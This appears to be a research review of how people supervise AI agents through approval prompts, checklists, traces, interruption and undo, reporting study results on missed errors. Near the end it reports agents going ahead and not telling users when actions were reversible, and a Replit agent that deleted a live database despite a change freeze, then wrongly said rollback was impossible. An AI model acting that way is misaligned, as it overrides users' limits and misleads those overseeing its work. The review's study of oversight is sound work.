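The detection rate was much higher in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, even though the bad commands in Anthropic's were clearly dangerous. One likely reason is that 7 of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also knew that their task was to supervise the assistant. The difference fits Norman's warning that people become complacent when automation rarely fails, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

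Reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter. For another group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent among those who saw all 18 prompts.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually, but they felt no less in control.

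The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. Users may reject a plan to add something they have just thought of, and they may ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult. Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) places plans and file comparisons among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, while the usual one-line command gives people little information.

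Changing a plan also does not show that someone has found its faults. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and the plans became slightly worse on average. The results from Anthropic's testers are much better evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent approval rate, because the researchers knew that all 1,053 commands should have been refused.

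Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent, and the time they had. The same person may therefore read some prompts carefully and click through others. One practitioner thought that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

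### Choosing when to ask

If people cannot give every action their full attention, an agent can ask them to check only at the points where a check is most useful. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates those points by weighing the time a check takes against the work that finding an error late would waste.

In the shopping task, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the first step is wrong and the user finds out only at the end, the agent has to repeat all eight, which takes 160 seconds. If a check after the third step catches the error, the agent repeats only three, which takes 60 seconds. The check is worthwhile if it takes less time than the 100 seconds saved multiplied by the chance that it catches such an error.

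Forty-eight people supervised agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the calculated points reduced the average time per task by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. These checks shortened tasks by about 29 per cent when the error came early, but lengthened them by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each check was also 38 per cent quicker on average, because people reviewed only the most recent steps. The experiment did not include a version that asked for approval at every step.

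The agents in these tasks got between 87.5 and 93 per cent of their steps right. For a more reliable agent, the same calculation would give fewer checks. It also counts only time and assumes the agent can redo the work, but an agent can't take back a sent email or restore a permanently deleted file. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

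## Experiments on checking after the agent has acted

People who delegate a task to an agent and check it afterward have to judge the work from what the agent left behind. Researchers have tried to make this easier with flowcharts, citations, checklists and live copies of the web pages the agent used. In most trials, people worked faster or felt more confident with the new display, but there is little evidence that they caught more errors.

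### Errors that users missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

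In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as someone might while busy with other work. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, to list all the tuna appetisers on a cooking website, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. Among the attempts that reached an answer, user and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong.

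The wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Opening the cart, which was the system record, would have shown that an item was missing.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also had to assume where the family lived, because Washington state residents pay different prices. Only two participants realised it had assumed the family lived outside the state. One knew because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

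The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. On the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. Nobody could tell from the final figure which assumption the agent had made, and a list of its clicks would not show a box that it left unticked.

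Some participants saw a warning sign and did nothing about it. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart with a box for each important action and arrows between the boxes. The second, the citation display, was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, each checked or unchecked, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. In the meeting example, "the participants know about Friday" would be a requirement, and "guests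 will see the change in their own calendars" might be an assumption.

Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the result was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information. The full trace was always available. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time |
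|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but the comparison is weak because each display had its own three tasks, and the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. The researchers also scored the displays differently. They counted "too little information" as a correct judgement for both wrong results in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

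People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the checklist, and they turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so part of the checklist's advantage may have come from the trace. One participant found the checklist's context "very torn apart" because it separated the requirements from the order of events.

Participants liked the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. The checklist could also show that the agent had failed to find something, which one participant thought the other displays hid. On average, participants ranked the checklist first by general preference and the original Magentic-UI trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check a result, the full trace came first. Participants seem to have recognised that they needed the detail, even though they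 disliked reading it.

### The checklist in a controlled comparison

The final study combined the checklist with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the old one, and half of each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the displays.

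Accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the old display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, but the detailed figures suggest that the new display did not help people catch more errors.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 |
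| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.05 out of 7 | 4.71 out of 7 |

The counts in the first two rows are inferred, because the paper gives only percentages and averages. With each display, 12 people made 48 judgements, 24 of wrong results and 24 of right ones, so the accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements. The paper also gives the average time and confidence for each kind of judgement. Weighting those averages by the counts in the table reproduces the published overall averages for the two displays, which are 232.87 and 221.28 seconds for time and 4.17 and 4.60 for confidence.

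If the counts are right, people detected 54 per cent of the wrong results with each display and accepted the other 11, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

The researchers measure each difference with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual values), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, average confidence in missed errors rose by 1.18 points. The standard deviation was about 1.35 points, so this was a rise of about 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85.

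With so few people, each value of g is very uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all results | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in missed errors | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

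The interval for accuracy extends from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study cannot show that the display makes no difference. The paper reports that people found errors faster with the new display, but the interval for speed includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Its calculation uses 11 missed errors per display and treats them as independent, although one person could miss several.

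With the old display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong result (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), so feeling unsure was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, the two confidence ratings were almost equal, and slightly higher for wrong results. If this pattern is real, people using the new display could no longer rely on their own doubt as a sign of an error.

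The 2025 article *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats overreliance as a behavior distinct from trust. By that definition, overreliance did not increase in this study, because people accepted as many wrong results as before. Their greater confidence could still matter later if it makes them less likely to check again before buying the annual pass.

The study may understate how much a display matters in everyday use. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the displays. They spent an average of nearly four minutes on each result, well above the 2.4 minutes that a check was worth in the earlier illustration. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

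### Why a reasonable process reassures people

In the study of the three displays, people who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Checking the process can help, since an agent that starts on the wrong website will probably get the wrong answer. But a sound plan can still go wrong in its details, as it did in the experiment by He and colleagues. A flowchart with the steps "find the price" and "multiply by four" looks the same whether or not the agent found the right price. This may be why people caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, though the difference in tasks could also explain it.

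The presence of evidence also reassured people. Some accepted a wrong result because the display had screenshots for every criterion they could think of, although they had not always opened every screenshot. In the final study, people often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere, but could still remember having checked the result carefully.

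Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have made this worse. A check mark usually means that someone has inspected something, but these marks reflected the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and deliberately followed the trace even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green mark. In the meeting example, if the agent wrongly recorded that it had sent the notices, "participants notified" would get a green mark, and the user would see the claim in "Done" again in a more convincing form.

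The researchers had good reason to do this, because an automated system that reads only the trace would probably repeat the same mistakes. The study therefore tested a better-organised version of the agent's account, not a checklist whose marks come from the shopping cart or the mail server. Such a checklist might catch errors the agent had missed.

Experiments on written reasoning suggest that people are also poor at spotting gaps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They could accept reasoning with a missing step because the step seemed too obvious to mention.

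### Finding information and judging the work

People can get better at finding things in a trace without getting better at judging the result. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a program of the same name that shows an agent's activity as a timeline, with separate views for its files, commands and messages. Eight people answered questions about two research projects that an agent had carried out. They used AgentGUI for one and the agent's standard viewer for the other.

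People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer. They answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the standard viewer. Without one person who scored 50 per cent, the average for the standard viewer would have been about 84 per cent.

The researchers asked people what the agent had done, how long each part had taken and which files it had produced. The answers were in the trace, and people were given guidance on where to look. Someone judging the work, however, has to decide what to look for, and the important fact may be missing from the trace or wrong in it. The participant who ordered garlic puffs could have correctly said how many items the log listed and still had the wrong order.

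AgentGUI also has an automated reviewer that breaks a task into criteria and checks them against the agent's files as well as its transcript. Including the files brings the review closer to independent evidence. In a test with four small models, one round of review raised the share of completed tasks by 6 to 34 percentage points, but the test measured only whether 15 required files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

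A larger experiment shows that people can look at an agent's work and still misjudge it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent. The team included Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debates. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

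Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 per cent. They rarely failed for lack of activity, because in 65 of the 71 they did something beyond running the supplied tests. The problems came later:

- In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5 tasks, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
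- In 5 tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4 tasks, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In one task, a program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. The user had to think of this test before any display could help.

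Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of the tasks for which they rated their confidence, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. A program might therefore be better able to detect whether a user needs help by asking "How thoroughly did you check?" than by asking "How sure are you?"

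Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Longer checking may have contributed to the fixes, but repairing the code also takes time, so the comparison does not show how much checking helped.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants made extra checks equally often before and after the feedback, but the later checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Because every participant got the feedback, practice could explain part of the improvement.

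A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Explanations compared with source text

An agent can support its result with an argument for it or with the material it used. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 162 people. Participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation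 written by a language model.

| Support | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are inferences from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. With 30 per cent of answers wrong and a detection rate of d, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1). With AI explanations, accuracy was 80.8 per cent and acceptance was 86.5 per cent, which gives a detection rate of about 40 per cent. The paper directly reports that people with AI explanations were significantly worse at recognising wrong answers.

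Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the people who accepted nearly everything were right about nearly all the correct answers. With a reliable agent, overall accuracy would be an even worse measure of how well users catch errors. If only 1 per cent of results were wrong, a user who never checked would be 99 per cent accurate.

The researchers in this experiment asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result shows what can happen when people mistake a justification for a check. A model told to look for errors might have helped them more.

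In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried giving people arguments on both sides. Participants judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
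|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference of seven percentage points from the group that saw only the answer could easily be due to chance. People accepted the same share of wrong answers with the model's reasoning as without it, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that showing the reasoning can make errors harder to detect. The argument for the answer is more clearly a concern, because people found it the most helpful explanation of how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards without any information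 about that process.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI's recommendation in 77 per cent of cases when they could not see its reasoning and about 81 per cent when they could. They had been told that the AI lacked an important piece of information that they had. Long and short versions of the reasoning had nearly the same effect, so shortening an agent's explanation may save time without making people more critical.

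Diagrams of the reasoning have not clearly helped either. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with plain text and 16 or 17 with two kinds of diagram. The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

For a web agent, the closest equivalent to the source paragraphs is the website. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their program, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the evidence. In one example, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could see the wrong city on the page, change it, and get the right list without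 starting again.

Fourteen people each checked and corrected eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and ordinary source links for the other four, and had the step-by-step trace for all eight. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with links. They also rated the work as less effort with HANSEL.

The gain in accuracy was much less certain. People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers (67.9 per cent) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7 per cent) with links. An experiment would need roughly 700 wrong answers per interface to have a good chance of confirming a difference of this size. Confidence again rose more clearly than accuracy, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

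A live page is a system record, but the user still depends on a model to choose which pages to show, and HANSEL missed about 14 per cent of the pages that mattered. HANSEL does make it easy to see when an agent has answered from general knowledge without visiting a relevant website, because there are then no pages to show.

### What a person's check adds

People who check an agent's work assume that they will improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested a version of this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI.

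Human-AI combinations did worse than whichever of the two had done better alone in the same experiment (g = −0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues incorrectly cite this analysis as showing that human-AI teams do worse than either alone.

The analysis did not compare ways of displaying an agent's work. In about 85 per cent of the comparisons, people chose between fixed options, usually after receiving advice from an AI. But the results suggest that a person's check is more likely to help when the person is better than the AI at the task. In those cases, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

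For example, in one set of experiments in the analysis, an AI identified birds with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The AI also scored 73 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people scored only 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule the AI.

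This fits the programming experiment, where beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Someone who delegates a calendar change to save time could easily make it themselves and knows what a correct result looks like, but a person who delegates a task because they can't do it may be unable to improve on the agent's answer, however clear the display is.

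An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

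In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the update, experiments with explanations had larger gains over people working alone. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will improve their average result, as the experiment with facts about endangered animals shows. The larger gains therefore do not mean that explanations help people catch errors.

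Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think harder before or while they get help from an AI. For example, a program can ask for the user's own answer before it shows the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance when people make decisions with an AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them to displays of agents' work, but neither group tested one.

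Asking users for their own answer suits decisions better than errands, because a user who first has to work out the answer gains little from delegating. Zhang and colleagues propose asking people to inspect a specific piece of evidence before they accept the result. This would be the cart for the pizza order and the record of which notices went out for the meeting.

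## Studies of interrupting, taking over and undoing

Finding an error and repairing it are separate abilities. Three people in the aquarium test noticed that the agent had estimated a price, but none of them got the right answer. In the earlier example, the user found 12 of 20 errors and repaired 9. Better repair tools could raise the number of repairs to 12 at most, because the user didn't notice the other 8 errors.

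Suppose the user sees that the agent is moving the meeting to the wrong Friday. The table lists the main ways to repair this.

| Means of repair | What the user does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | Stops the agent before its next action | The meeting has already moved, and nobody knows |
| Editing the remaining plan | Changes the steps that are still to come | Finished steps stay as they are |
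| Taking over | Corrects the calendar by hand, then hands control back | The agent doesn't take the correction into account |
| Returning to an earlier step | Corrects the date and has the agent repeat what follows | The agent sends a second set of notices |
| Undoing | Restores the old date | Participants who read the notice still expect Friday |

An interruption can even cause the failure described at the start of this reference. If the user stops the agent after it moves the meeting but before it sends the notices, two colleagues may still arrive on Thursday.

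### Four systems for sharing the work

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows each action the agent proposes for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can reject the action, or take over the page and later hand control back. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users edit the plan and take over the browser during a task.

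*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent's plan inside a researcher's document. The researcher can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves, edit a step's results, and rerun the step. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives a person and an agent a shared workspace in which either can act without waiting for the other.

The table covers only the tests with real people.

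| System | People and tasks | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot | Three of the paper's authors, 27 web tasks | Agent alone, people alone | 95% success together, 48% for the agent, 89% for people |
| Magentic-UI | 12 people, three web tasks at once | None | 5 of 12 would like to use it frequently |
| Cocoa | 16 researchers, questions from their own projects | Chat with the same agent | Easier to steer (4 out of 5 instead of 3), no significant difference in ease of use or usefulness |
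| Collaborative Gym | 99 people, 150 sessions of travel planning, writing about related research, or data analysis | The agent's result without help | Users preferred the joint result in 86%, 66% and 74% of cases |

None of these studies counted how many of the agent's errors people repaired, though CowPilot comes closest. If the agent would have failed at the same tasks it failed when working alone, people's help turned about nine in ten of those failures into successes. People took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in an average task, compared with 9.9 steps when they worked alone.

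But the people were researchers who had built the system and were watching every step. Unless the user overruled it, the software also recorded the agent's own assessment of whether each task had succeeded, so an error that nobody noticed could have counted as a success. The agent took the last step in 52 per cent of tasks, only slightly more than the 48 per cent it completed alone, so much of the gain may have come from people finishing the work themselves. With a much weaker model, the pair succeeded in 81 per cent of tasks, fewer than people did without an agent.

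The preferences in Collaborative Gym also don't clearly show that users corrected the agent's errors. The agent working alone received only the opening request, while the other agent could ask users about their tastes and priorities during the work. Users then judged a result they had helped to shape. They made 21 to 32 per cent of their moves directly in the workspace, and the rest were mostly messages. In 65 per cent of the sessions, Shao and colleagues found communication failures, such as an agent not telling the user it had finished.

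A smaller experiment with the same system tested the freedom to interrupt. For each of two tasks, travel planning and data analysis, twenty professionals tried one version in which they could act at any time and another in which they had to wait their turn. They preferred the first version in 70 per cent of comparisons. They rated the finished work almost equally, at 0.84 and 0.81 out of 1 for travel plans and 0.81 and 0.79 for data analysis.

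### When people step in

Ordinary users intervene in very different ways. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with CowPilot and chose half of the tasks themselves. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in late and kept control until the end, and others made short corrections and handed the task back. People took about 16 per cent of the steps if the share is calculated from the paper's averages, but 35 per cent if it is calculated from the totals.

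People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated itself or couldn't operate a menu. They also stepped in when watching the agent choose made them realize they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. They were then correcting their own request as much as the agent's work, and a user who reads only the final report has no chance to do that. A few people stopped the agent in advance because they feared it would make a mistake they couldn't reverse.

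Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent would ask only at those moments. Their best model predicted 85.3 per cent of steps correctly, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention, although the model was better at identifying when users would step in. Sixteen people rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8 per cent higher on average than users had rated the original, on questions about effort, control and speed, not errors. A model trained on users' interventions may also learn to predict none where users tend to overlook mistakes, so the agent would not ask there.

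### Changing the plan and going back

Participants in the Magentic-UI study often changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four of the 12 asked for a way to correct a finished step and run the task again from there. This would have helped most when they had been busy elsewhere and found the error late. Taking over from the agent did not always work, because some websites' tests for human visitors rejected the participants too.

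A user may also decide that a repair isn't worth the trouble. One participant knew that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes but didn't correct it, since five was "probably good enough".

Cocoa lets users go back. Researchers using it spent 15 per cent of their session editing the agent's results, compared with 3 per cent when they had to ask for changes in a chat, and they spent less time just reading. They deleted about two of every 13 items that a step produced. Nobody can say how many of those deletions removed errors, because the tasks were open research questions without a correct answer.

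When a user changes an early step, Cocoa runs the later ones again, so some researchers using it checked each step before starting the next. New plans also replaced old steps whose results people sometimes still wanted. Repeating a literature search does little harm, but an agent that repeats an errand might email the client twice.

### Simulated users

Language models can stand in for users cheaply, but they don't have to notice errors the way people do. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a collection of tasks for general assistants. It answered 30.3 per cent correctly alone and 51.9 per cent, or about 35 more questions, with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question.

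The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent asked, and answered the question itself if the agent gave no answer. The agent asked for help in 10 per cent of the tasks, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18 per cent, or about 29 questions, so some of the gain probably came from those answers. The experiment shows that well-informed help is valuable, but the simulated user never had to recognise that a finished answer was wrong.

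In Collaborative Gym, involving simulated users improved the finished work but left more tasks unfinished. The table gives the results for travel plans under a limit of 30 steps. The last column counts every unfinished plan as zero, which the paper does not do.

| Agent | Plans finished | Average score of finished plans | Average score of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
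| GPT-4o with simulated user | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simulated user | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

By this measure, the simulated user helped Claude but not GPT-4o. Real users finished every task because they persisted until they got a result. These models are old, and current ones would probably run out of steps less often.

Simulations can test interruptions more precisely than studies with people can. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) replays a web task and inserts a new request after a set fraction of the agent's actions. This tests whether an agent can adapt to a correction, but not whether a person would have noticed the problem in time to make one.

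### How undo works

Software can undo an agent's work by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the earlier state. It can also log each operation and perform the opposite one, such as deleting a file that the agent created. If neither is possible, someone has to take a compensating action, such as issuing a refund, to make up for the original one.

OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps both a log of file changes and snapshots of the project. Its undo command reverses the latest entry in the log. The log misses changes made by other programs that the agent runs, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files.

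Compensation comes from database research. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that in a design called a saga, programmers split a long transaction into small ones and pair each with an operation that undoes its side effects. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to agents by keeping the inputs and results of every step so that it can be reversed later. The RAC paper objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating operation, so the repair can also contain a model's mistake. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail for reasons such as a missing permission, and may not reverse every consequence.

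*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must already have permission to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a client meeting to Friday, put the new date in the agenda file, email the client and pay the deposit for a room. The agent does all four, but for the wrong Friday.

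| Action | What the user can restore | What takes a further action |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | The old agenda, from a saved copy | Combining versions, if a colleague has edited the file since |
| Calendar change | The old date, by moving the entry back | Telling guests who have already seen the wrong date |
| Email | Nothing, once the client has received it | Sending a correction |
| Payment | Nothing directly | Getting a refund, if the venue agrees, perhaps minus a fee |

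The order of the steps also affects how much a user can undo. If the agent sends the email and the payment last, a user who interrupts it after the calendar change can still restore everything, as long as no guest has seen the new date. This is a practical reason to put approval prompts just before those two actions.

Even undoing a file edit is less safe than it looks. In eight small test cases by Waghmare and Sufi, another person edited a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its original state,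 so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown the undo as successful.

Whether undo works can also depend on details that users have no reason to know. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a box with formatting.

These experiments involved no users, and neither did *UndoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can recover from failures by themselves. It found severe duplicate effects when a change went through but the confirmation got lost, which in the example could mean a second deposit. Such tests don't show how often people find an undo command, understand what it will restore, and notice that it is about to erase a colleague's work. Many systems may not offer undo at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting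 memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Agents can also take more risks when their actions can be undone. When Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their tests with reversible actions, several older agents became much more likely to go ahead while it was still unclear which record the user meant. In one of these tests, 12 agents went ahead at least some of the time, and 11 of them told the user in no more than half of those runs, which matters because an undo button doesn't help users who don't know there is anything to undo.

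### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also gave him a false answer about whether the damage could be repaired. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

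When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible in this case. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report, quotes Lemkin's post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

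Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it "manually", while Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, a commentary from the same month, agrees with The Register that the rollback restored it. Replit's own instructions were a better source on recovery than the agent was. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that they already described database changes as part of a rollback.

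The agent admitted the damage but wrongly described it as permanent, which is the reverse of falsely reporting success. This error could have led Lemkin to give up or to rebuild the data from scratch. A user who learns about a failure from the agent may also depend on the agent to find out what can be done.

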